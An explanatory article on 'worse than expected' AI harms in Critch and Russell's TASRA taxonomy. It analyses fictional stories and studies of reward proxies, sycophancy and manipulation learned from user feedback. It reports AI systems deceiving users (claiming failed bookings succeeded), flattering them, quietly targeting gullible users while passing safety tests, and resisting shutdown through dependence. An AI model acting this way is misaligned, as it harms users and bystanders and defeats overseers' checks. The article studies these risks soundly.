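# "Worse than expected" AI harms: Type 3 in Critch and Russell's TASRA taxonomy

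## What does "worse than expected" mean, and how does the harm come about?

"Worse than expected" describes large harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does by mistake when its makers meant it to have a large and mostly good effect on society. It is the third of six types of harm in *TASRA* (2023), short for "A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. They use "societal-scale" to mean harm to a whole society or its institutions, such as a financial system or a supply chain, or sufficiently widespread harm to individuals.

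Critch and Russell write that most earlier technical papers on such risks dealt with a single advanced system pursuing the wrong goals. They wanted to cover a wider range of risks. In *TASRA*, the short forum post that announced the paper, Critch (2023) wrote that it was partly motivated by recent calls from the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. Critch also hoped to persuade people outside the field that "logically exhaustive arguments" are a good way to find risks. The paper offers stories and reasoning, but no probabilities or data on how often any of the six types occurs.

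### The decision tree

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from fault tree analysis, a technique in safety engineering. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how an analyst starts from an event to avoid, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Critch and Russell start from the event "AI technology precipitates harm at a societal scale" and ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology.

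| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is there a unified group, such as a company or a military, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility: many creators built it and no one of them answers for it |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2, "bigger than expected": a lab leak, or a product that spreads much further than planned |
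| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, "worse than expected": a large, well-meant intervention that goes wrong |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4, wilful indifference: they accept harm as a side effect of profit or influence |
| Are they primarily state actors? | Type 5, criminal weaponization (if yes, Type 6, state weaponization) |

Each question has only two answers, so every societal-scale harm from AI fits somewhere in the table. Ordinary fault trees are not exhaustive in this way. According to NASA's handbook, they include only the faults the analyst judges realistic. Critch and Russell make their taxonomy exhaustive by asking about people's accountability and expectations instead of about broken parts, but they acknowledge that exhaustiveness is easy to achieve. They point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number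 would also be exhaustive, but useless. A taxonomy is useful if it helps identify new risks or suggests what to do about them.

A harm belongs to Type 3 when identifiable makers created the technology together, expected it to have a major impact, and did not expect it to pose a substantial risk. The third condition is about what the makers actually expected, which may differ from what a careful maker would have foreseen. Critch and Russell give the example of a popular product that "creates problems and partially solves them only for its users".

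The tree sorts harms by who made the technology and what they thought, so it doesn't explain how a well-meant product comes to do harm. Harms with the same three answers could come about through many different mechanisms. Critch and Russell illustrate the mechanism only in the two short fictional stories they tell under this heading.

### The email helper and the mediator

In Story 3a, "The Cynical Email Helper", a technology company with over a billion users releases a feature that reads a person's email and drafts full replies. Many users can't see why the helper suggests what it does, so the company adds a private note explaining each draft. When Julia invites the user to a party at 8:00, the helper drafts a reply warmly accepting and asking whether 9:00 would be all right. In the private note, it reminds the user of a meeting with Kevin until 8:30 and says there is no need to mention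 this to Julia, who might be jealous or offended.

The company has programmed the helper to improve from positive feedback, which means the user chose to send the suggested message. Users send more of the suggestions when the note makes them nervous, for instance by pointing out how the other person might get angry, because they feel that the helper is supporting them through a tricky situation. So the helper drifts towards advice that leads people to keep secrets and fear giving offence. A large part of the population grows anxious about writing to anyone. People also become easier to offend, because plain speaking has become rare. Years pass before everyone notices the pattern, and the makers wish they had asked users a simple question such as "how are you feeling about your email today?"

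Story 3b, "The Corrupt Mediator", describes the same mechanism among governments instead of friends. A new company sells software that helps large institutions settle conflicts when the volume of communication overwhelms their staff. Neighbouring governments start using it to negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns strategies that increase engagement (how much its customers use it), which the company treats as a sign of good performance. It becomes very good at resolving the short-term disputes that trouble individual officials, who are relieved and satisfied. But the agreements between their governments grow more and more complex, until the governments cannot conduct foreign affairs without the software. International trade relations go into a long decline that no single country can negotiate its way out of. Wars gradually become more frequent because governments have less reason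 to cooperate.

In neither story does the software break down, and in neither does anyone at the company design the harmful behaviour. The software learned it.

### Learning from a stand-in

The learning method here is reinforcement learning, which Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, defined as learning from positive and negative numerical rewards for good and bad behaviour. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to beat its creator, already used it in 1956.

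For the email helper, the loop would run roughly like this. The helper writes a draft and a note, with some variation in wording. If the user sends the draft, that counts as a reward, and the next update makes the wording that came before it slightly more likely. Over a billion users, even a small difference in send rates between two styles of note is enough to shift the wording. Alarming notes happen to precede more sends, so they become more common, even if nobody writes an instruction to make users nervous. The software doesn't need any concept of nervousness for this to happen.

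The company wanted people to be better off. It couldn't measure that directly, so it counted sends. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a benefit that is hard to measure, and the trouble in both stories begins when the proxy no longer reflects the benefit. As Critch and Russell write, "using a technology frequently is not the same as benefiting from it."

They use the word *alignment* for the fairly narrow problem of ensuring that one AI system serves one user's interests, though elsewhere the word often covers much more. Within that problem, they describe three things a system may learn to do when its reward comes from its users.

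One is deception. If the learning objective consists entirely of user feedback, a system can score well partly by tricking the user into thinking it is more helpful than it is. Critch and Russell call another racketeering, after the criminal business of causing trouble and then selling protection from it. If the objective rises with engagement, a system may learn to create new problems for its users that make them rely on it more, either by weakening the users themselves or by raising what other people expect of them. The last is self-preservation. A system that earns reward only while people use it has an incentive to prevent them from turning it off, and it can do so through deception or racketeering. The argument doesn't require a system that schemes, only a training process that rewards these behaviours more than honest help.

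The email helper shows how one can gradually turn into another. At first the social danger in Julia's invitation is mostly imaginary, and the user who feels rescued from it overestimates how much the helper has helped. After a few years of this, people have become easier to offend, so the next invitation really is delicate and the user does need help with it. In the mediator story, racketeering leads to something like self-preservation, because a government that can no longer manage its own treaties without the software cannot easily switch it off.

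The two stories, however, require different things of the learning process, which affects how plausible each one is. An alarming note makes the user more likely to send the current message, so a system that optimizes only for immediate reward can discover this tactic by chance. A needlessly complicated treaty increases engagement only months or years later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this difference in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They noted that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve either by predicting its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. They then built very simple tests in which a learner could give up some immediate reward to make its future task easier.

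Ordinary short-sighted learning algorithms almost never took the second route. The researchers also tested an outer layer of selection, which trained many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically overwrote the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large populations of copies, the learners often took the second route. In a simulated news service, the same outer layer made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. One learner set to ignore future reward altogether still kept trading present reward for later reward in three of five runs.

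These are toy simulations, and the simulated readers changed their interests because Krueger and colleagues programmed them to, so the experiments provide evidence about learning algorithms, not people. Even so, they suggest that Story 3b, unlike Story 3a, requires some process that selects over a long period, such as a company keeping whichever version of its software retained the most clients over the year.

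### An example with numbers

The following figures are invented to illustrate how a proxy can go wrong. Suppose the helper can attach either a plain note or an anxious one to its drafts. Each message sent is worth 1 unit to the user, and each anxious note causes worry that subtracts 0.5 units, whether or not the message is sent.

| Per 100 emails | Plain notes | Anxious notes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions sent | 60 | 70 |
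| Cost in worry | 0 | 50 |
| True benefit to the user | 60 | 20 |

Training on the number of messages sent selects the anxious notes because they lead to 70 sends rather than 60, even though they leave the user with a third of the benefit. More data won't help, since it would only confirm that anxious notes get more messages sent.

Now suppose the company asks users how they feel, as the makers in the story wished they had done, and subtracts the measured worry, multiplied by a weight *w*, from the reward. Plain notes still score 60. Anxious notes score 70 − 50*w*, which is below 60 only if *w* is greater than 0.2. A company that took worry at all seriously would set *w* higher than that.

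But surveys miss some of this worry, because people who have been uneasy about their email for years may regard it as normal, and others won't connect the feeling with the software. If the survey detects only a quarter of the worry, the measured worry drops from 50 to 12.5, and *w* has to exceed 0.8 before the company chooses the plain notes. If it detects less than a fifth, even a company that gives measured worry its full weight will keep choosing the anxious notes.

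Julia receives the evasive reply and may sense that something is off, but a survey of the helper's users won't reach her as a recipient. Suppose the anxious notes were much milder and did the user only 0.05 units of harm each. The user would then be better off with them, at 65 units against 60, and a perfect survey with a weight of 1 would correctly show this. If each evasive message also did its recipient 0.2 units of harm, the 70 messages would do 14 units of harm, and the total for everyone would be 51. The plain notes would have been better for the group, though every user was right to prefer the anxious ones. Alignment in the narrow sense can't catch this failure, because the system is serving its user. Critch and Russell therefore want the analysis to include at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society.

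### How general is the problem?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simplified mathematical model to study when proxies go wrong. In the model, a person cares about a number of attributes of the world, a machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them all. The paper proves that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could still trade a little of it for more of an attribute in its objective, so it would not yet have settled. The paper also identifies the conditions under which the person's losses have no limit.

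Their example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers put only the first two into the objective, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Overall benefit rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. This pattern fits Type 3 rather well, because makers who judged their product by its first months would see a real improvement and have good reason to expect more.

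However, the theorem assumes that the objective never changes and that the attributes compete for the same limited resources. Sends and peace of mind may not compete in this way, since a clear, calm note might increase both. As long as such improvements remain available, training on sends does users no harm. The harm in the story depends on alarming notes producing more sends than the best calm ones, and Critch and Russell simply stipulate that they do.

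More recently, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of software exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that designers can typically fix the problem by modifying the objective. But they also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any fixed objective about outcomes causes catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. The email helper is far less capable than that, so the theorems don't apply to it, and its harm is large because a billion people use it. Competence still makes the helper more harmful, since a version that couldn't pick out the phrasings that move people would have left its users calmer.

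### What has to be true for the stories to work

If designers can usually repair a bad objective, a Type 3 harm of this kind occurs only under conditions where nobody repairs it. The two stories rely on three such conditions.

The software has to keep learning from its users after release. This was unusual for language products when Critch and Russell wrote, and it may still be a minority practice. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete feature on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. In the engineers' simplified scoring rule, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing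 scores zero. Under this rule, the plain notes in the invented email example would average 0.35 per suggestion and the anxious ones 0.45, so the anxious notes would again be favoured. Most other providers, according to the engineers, train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples. Cursor has since extended the approach to its coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Products without such a loop could reproduce the story more slowly if the company trained each new release on what users of the last one had accepted.

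The harm also has to be slow, because if the helper had made its users miserable within a week, they would have complained or left. Companies commonly test a change by giving it to only some users and comparing them with the rest after a few weeks. Such a test would show more messages sent and hardly any difference in mood. A longer test would understate the damage, because the harm spreads through the messages themselves. People in the comparison group would also receive guarded, evasive email and grow more anxious, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

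The third condition is that nobody with the power to change the reward is measuring what matters. For the users' own worry, this is the easiest of the three conditions to doubt, since a company of that size can afford a survey. It is much easier to believe for the recipients, or for the slow decline in trade between countries that all use the same mediator, where no single company has the data or the job of collecting it. If the makers measure the harm and carry on regardless, they can no longer claim not to have expected it, and the case moves from Type 3 to Type 4.

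## Is it misalignment, an accident, or something else?

Whether a harm is Type 3 depends on what the makers expected, so an investigator would read the company's minutes and internal messages to find out. The investigator would test the software to learn whether it is misaligned, because misalignment is about how a system behaves.

Misalignment and Type 3 harm can each occur without the other, as four versions of the email helper show. In each version, a single company makes the helper, expects it to have a major impact and intends no harm. "Misaligned" here has Critch and Russell's narrow meaning, that the system fails to serve its own user.

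| | The makers expect no substantial risk | The makers expect one and release it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned: the helper harms its own user | Type 3: the email helper as the story has it | Type 4: the same helper, released after a trial showed that it makes users anxious |
| Aligned: the helper serves its user but harms other people | Type 3: a helper whose evasive replies save the sender trouble and hurt the recipients | Type 4: the same helper, released after recipients in a trial complained |

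The bottom row of the table depends on the narrow definition of misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. If the standard is society's intentions, a helper that hurts recipients is also misaligned, and so, probably, is almost any system that causes a Type 3 harm. But the broader definition is less useful for choosing a remedy, because it covers both rows, and training the helper to serve its user better would fix only the problem in the top one. Under either definition, the harm a misaligned system causes can still be Type 4.

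### Accidents

"Accident" looks like a closer match because it also involves expectations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". It sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. The email helper belongs with cases where the designer chose the wrong objective, so that maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

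"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate two ways a badly specified objective can cause an accident. If the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, it causes a negative side effect, since vases aren't part of its objective. If it switches off its own vision so that it can't find any mess, it hacks its reward. TASRA's email helper hacks a reward that was supposed to track usefulness by frightening users into pressing "send", and the growing distrust among everyone else is a side effect.

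The remedies that Amodei and colleagues discuss for side effects are technical, such as penalising a system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Such a penalty is hard to apply to Type 3, where the makers want a major impact, because it would have to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, which is the problem the makers failed to solve. The paper also assumes that systems which only give people recommendations typically have limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control things directly. That assumption fits the email helper badly, because the helper does harm through recommendations alone.

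*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accident" more strictly, only for harm that occurs despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices. The harm in Story 3a might not qualify, because the company never asked its users how they felt. It would still be Type 3, which includes harm caused by careless makers as well as careful ones.

### Structural causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that sorting risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step in a long chain of causes. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They propose a third perspective, which they call structural. By their test, it makes sense to treat a harm as an accident if a more careful engineer would have made it much less likely. The structural perspective applies when the risk would have stayed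 about the same whatever any one person or organisation did, because the cause then lies in the incentives they all face.

The email helper counts as an accident by this test, because one company could have prevented the harm by changing one reward. That would no longer be true if users would have switched to a rival's more gripping helper, but the story mentions no rival. The mediator is harder to classify because the answer depends on whose behaviour one imagines changing. Its maker could also have chosen a better reward, but none of the governments could have escaped the harm alone.

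The distinction matters because it affects which remedies would work. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better vision software wouldn't have helped, but regulation and clear legal liability might have, because they change the incentives for every company at once. One crash is far too small to count as societal-scale harm, but it suggests that a Type 3 harm that surprises outsiders may result from a risk that someone inside the company knowingly took.

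### Mistakes and malfunctions

Critch and Russell describe Type 3 as technology that turns out "harmful by mistake". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, lists "mistakes" as an area of risk, alongside misuse, misalignment and structural risks. The email helper doesn't belong in that area, despite the similar wording.

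They define a mistake as a short run of outputs that does harm for reasons outside the system, such as a joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't said so. Misalignment covers harm that a system does "knowingly", but they define knowledge so broadly that it includes any cause present in the system or its training, even one the system couldn't put into words. The helper writes alarming notes because its training rewarded them, so by this definition it is misaligned. They give a very similar example of an assistant that learns to agree with its users because the people rating its answers preferred to see their own views repeated.

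The difference matters because mistakes and misalignment call for different remedies. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so Shah and colleagues recommend making systems more capable, among other measures. Greater capability would make the email helper worse. For misalignment, they recommend oversight in which people learn all the information the system had when it produced an output. An overseer who saw that nervousness predicted the reward could have changed the reward.

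That would not cover the later part of the story, when a whole population has become quick to take offence. Shah and colleagues classify harms as structural risks if nobody intends them and they build up slowly enough for people to respond. One of their examples is AI companions that distract people from real relationships. They leave structural risks out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply alone. They also warn that their four areas of risk overlap, so the email helper can belong to two of them.

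The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) spreads the parts of the story even more widely, across three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It discusses imperfect proxies as a source of misalignment under malfunctions, where the remedies are better training and oversight. Products that manipulate people because their developers optimised them for engagement come under malicious use, although the report acknowledges that such effects can be unintended. It finds mixed evidence for every proposed remedy for them. The gradual loss of people's ability to judge for themselves is a systemic risk, and the suggested remedies include teaching people to use AI well. If a company gave each category to a different team, it could easily end up with nobody responsible for the email helper.

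*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and codes the causes of each by entity (human or AI), intent and timing. Under its definitions, the email helper's harm would be unintentional, because it is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and it would come after deployment. The entity is less clear, because the software learned the behaviour, people chose the reward, and the harm depends on how users respond. The repository has an "other" code for such cases, which also covers unclear causes and accounts for 21% of the coded risks. The choice of entity matters because Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators might use technical standards for risks from AI systems and training requirements for risks from human decisions.

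The Repository also defines an "intentional" risk as an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. Read literally, this definition includes harm that the makers foresee but don't want. Critch and Russell call this wilful indifference and keep it separate from deliberate attacks. The Repository's line between unintentional and intentional risks therefore falls almost exactly between Type 3 and Type 4.

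### The borders with Type 2 and Type 4

Type 3 differs from Type 2, "bigger than expected", in how much impact the makers foresaw. In Story 2b, "The Indulging Advice Bot", developers create a chatbot that helps people talk about stress in their lives. In a six-month trial, users report a large benefit and almost never regret using it, so the developers release a free offline version. More than half of people aged 20 to 30 come to use it regularly. The bot often advises people to "get some distance from their stressors", and many begin to consider leaving their job or university. Normally the thought would pass, but their friends have had the same advice and are considering the same thing. Whole groups of friends leave together, public education suffers and unemployment rises.

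This story doesn't depend on a bad reward. Unlike the email company, the trial measured benefit, and its result was correct for the people who took part. But it didn't recruit groups of friends, so it couldn't show what would happen when friends all heard the same advice. Critch and Russell conclude that a system should behave differently, and usually more cautiously, when many copies of it are running.

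But if a company with a billion users had released the same bot, expecting it to be a hit, the same harm would have been Type 3. The software, the advice, the unemployment and the remedy would all be the same, so in this case the type depends almost entirely on how popular the makers expected the bot to be.

The distinction between Type 3 and Type 4 matters more. In Story 4, "Harmful A/B Testing", a company, X-corp, has an automated system that tests new settings and keeps those that attract more users. Critch and Russell point out that the system learns the same trick as the corrupt mediator, gaining users by getting existing ones to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is adequately checking whether the product benefits its users, but there is never a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One employee brings in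 an outside auditor, but the testing system is too opaque for the auditor to reach a conclusion. No regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and the company carries on.

A product can move from Type 3 to Type 4 without any change to its code, as people at the company learn about the harm it causes. Its makers need better measurements while they don't know about the harm, but once they know and are profiting from it, they may need outside pressure. Critch and Russell doubt that employees could easily bring about a change without such pressure.

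However, X-corp may not expect harm. Its employees complain that checks are missing but haven't demonstrated any harm, and the audit finds no fault. Managers may honestly believe that the product is fine and have deliberately avoided finding out otherwise. Critch and Russell place the story under wilful indifference, which in effect treats a refusal to look as equivalent to knowing. That seems sensible, because otherwise a company could keep its products in Type 3 indefinitely by never running the survey. But it means that the third question in the tree is partly about what the makers *should* have expected, which its wording doesn't suggest.

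The story also leaves unclear whose expectations count. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for presuming that a system's creators share a single intention. They solve this for technology with many separate creators by giving it its own type, but that doesn't help with X-corp, a single company whose staff disagree about whether its product is safe.

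### Developers who expect danger

The wording of the tree creates another difficulty, which Critch and Russell don't raise. Their paper opens with a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Anyone who signed it presumably believes that AI poses a substantial risk to society. If that belief settles the third question, then no harm from these executives' products can be Type 3, however harmless the product seemed. Harm from an email feature would count as wilful indifference because its makers feared an unrelated risk from AI, whereas the same harm could be Type 3 if they had been less worried.

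A natural approach is to consider what developers expected separately for each product and each harm. An executive can fear that some future system will escape human control and still expect an email helper to do no serious harm. If the helper then makes a population anxious, the harm is Type 3.

This reply works, but it means that a general-purpose chatbot no longer has one type. It might be Type 4 for the cyberattacks its makers foresee and Type 3 for the anxiety they don't. That is tolerable, since the tree was always meant to classify harms. A more serious problem is that a harm's type now depends on how one describes it. The same harm could be described as "people will become afraid to tell Julia about Kevin", which hardly anyone could have expected, or as "some users will be worse off", which almost anyone would expect. A company defending itself will prefer the narrow description and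 its critics the broad one, and the tree contains no rule for choosing between them.

One possible rule is to use the broadest description from which the makers could still have known what to test for. "Training on engagement may make users anxious or dependent" is specific enough, because a company could check for it before release, but "some users will be worse off" is too vague.

Under this rule, fewer harms count as Type 3 as knowledge spreads. Critch and Russell described the mechanism in 2023. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had cited multiple studies that found psychological dependence among users of products optimised for engagement, and the companies that reviewed their report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If one of these companies released the email helper today, it would find it much harder than the company in the story to claim that nobody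 there had thought of the danger, though this doesn't prove that any particular product team expects harm.

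## Has anything like this happened with real AI systems?

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user excessively is usually called *sycophancy*.

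OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including one to the model's memory of its users, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. So the proxy was one of several contributing changes, and OpenAI doesn't separate its effect from the rest.

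The checks before release missed the problem. The new version did well on standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. But the new reward had trained the model to be liked, so testing whether people liked it was unlikely to reveal the fault. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

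OpenAI noticed the problem with its update in about two days, while the makers of the email helper in Story 3a take years to notice what they have done. Extreme flattery is easy to spot, and a milder version might have lasted much longer. OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the update harmed, so the episode is better described as a near miss than as societal-scale harm.

If the harm had been widespread, its type would have depended on what OpenAI expected. The company thought this would be "a fairly subtle update" and didn't announce it. It also admitted that it hadn't made personal advice a primary focus, because far fewer people had used ChatGPT for that a year earlier. Both facts suggest Type 2, "bigger than expected". But its staff had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy,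 which points towards Type 4, wilful indifference.

Type 3 still seems the best fit, though an imperfect one. OpenAI considered the update subtle, but ChatGPT already had a major impact. Knowing that a model tends to flatter users is different from expecting a particular release to do substantial harm, especially when testers complained mostly about tone and style.

OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most because it allows a tester's judgement to override the proxy. OpenAI didn't promise to remove user ratings from the reward.

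### What models learn from users' reactions

Meta published a cleaner test of a similar reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji from users, then added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active the following week.

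They then compared three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Replies became more positive and "bubbly", while the models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training pushed too hard on hearts, the chatbot began closing with "Bye! Sending Love!", which may have earned more hearts because people often give one at the end of a conversation. Rewarding hearts also discouraged proper refusals, since users are unlikely to give a heart when refused.

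This confirms the first step of the email story with a commercial product and real users. Training on a reaction produces more of that reaction, and some of the gain comes from sacrificing what the reaction was supposed to measure. However, Han and colleagues could see the trade-off because they scored helpfulness and safety separately. They didn't measure whether any version left its users better or worse off.

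In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would encourage someone's drug use for a better rating. Because testing this on the public would be unethical, they used other language models to play the users. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, talk to these simulated users, and repeatedly retrained it based on which replies those users liked. In one setting, the user wanted support for a harmful habit. In another, the user wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

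The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, encouraging the habits and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made only a minority of users in the first setting gullible and hinted at this in their background descriptions. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the other users sound advice.

This is probably the study's most troubling result for Type 3, because it weakens the remedy that the makers of the email helper wished they had used. A survey of 1,000 users would include about 20 of the people being harmed, and their answers would barely change the average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either, because the model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original.

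Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. The first mixed ordinary safety-training examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could have made a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful. The second fix used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

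The same pattern appeared in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. The main weakness is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided how gullible people would respond and wrote cues to their gullibility into the text. They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies in a similar way. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how many such users there are or how easily a model could recognise them.

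El and Zou (2025) also used simulated people in *Moloch's Bargain*, but trained their models to win over an audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and learned from the ones that simulated readers preferred. Deceptive or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. Some of the relative increases were large because the starting rates were low. In the largest, the share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%. At least in sales, what the trained model learned also worked on real people, who preferred its product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

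*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they were meant to imitate. The researchers trained a small model on ratings that people around the world had given to chatbots in 2023, then brought back 530 of those people, from 52 countries, to try it alongside other models without knowing which was which. The simulated versions of these participants held their own conversations and picked the real person's favourite of four models only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But on average the simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as the real ones did, which makes the general direction of the earlier simulations more believable than any detail about individual users.

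The experiment is also useful because the models were trained on ratings from real people. The trained models scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.6 points higher for seeking a relationship with the user, than models that hadn't learned from the ratings. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of both traits. But they rewarded specific, tailored content about twice as strongly as sycophancy, so much of what the models learned was probably good for users.

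Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether their models singled out vulnerable people. One of the models learned a separate profile for each participant, but participants rated it only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than a model trained on everyone's ratings together. This suggests that a model doesn't automatically become tailored to individuals when it has a limited number of ratings from each person. But the result isn't much reassurance about a product that keeps retraining on data from millions of users.

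### Harm that users like

A company that follows its user ratings will keep a harmful behaviour only if users like that behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether they do, using conflicts between people. They first gave 11 leading models requests for advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. When given Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had agreed were in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

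They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. This experiment was the most realistic and had the smallest effects. People whose chatbot was sycophantic felt about 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot challenged them, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it for similar questions.

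Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't weaken its effect on their judgement, so remedies that rely on labels may not work. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

The study compared approving replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. All the participants were in the United States. The researchers measured what people intended to do just after a single exchange and did not follow up to see whether they apologised to the other person.

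Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use instead. They had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They searched for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user handing over one personal decision after another.

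The severe forms were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. Milder forms were more common when the subject was personal. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the user gave some sign of it, such as acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in about one conversation in 2,100, and their actions in about one in 5,600. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret a decision don't always tell the chatbot.

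Some of these cases look a lot like the email helper. People had Claude write their messages to partners, relatives and former partners, sent them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the study couldn't measure what the recipients thought.

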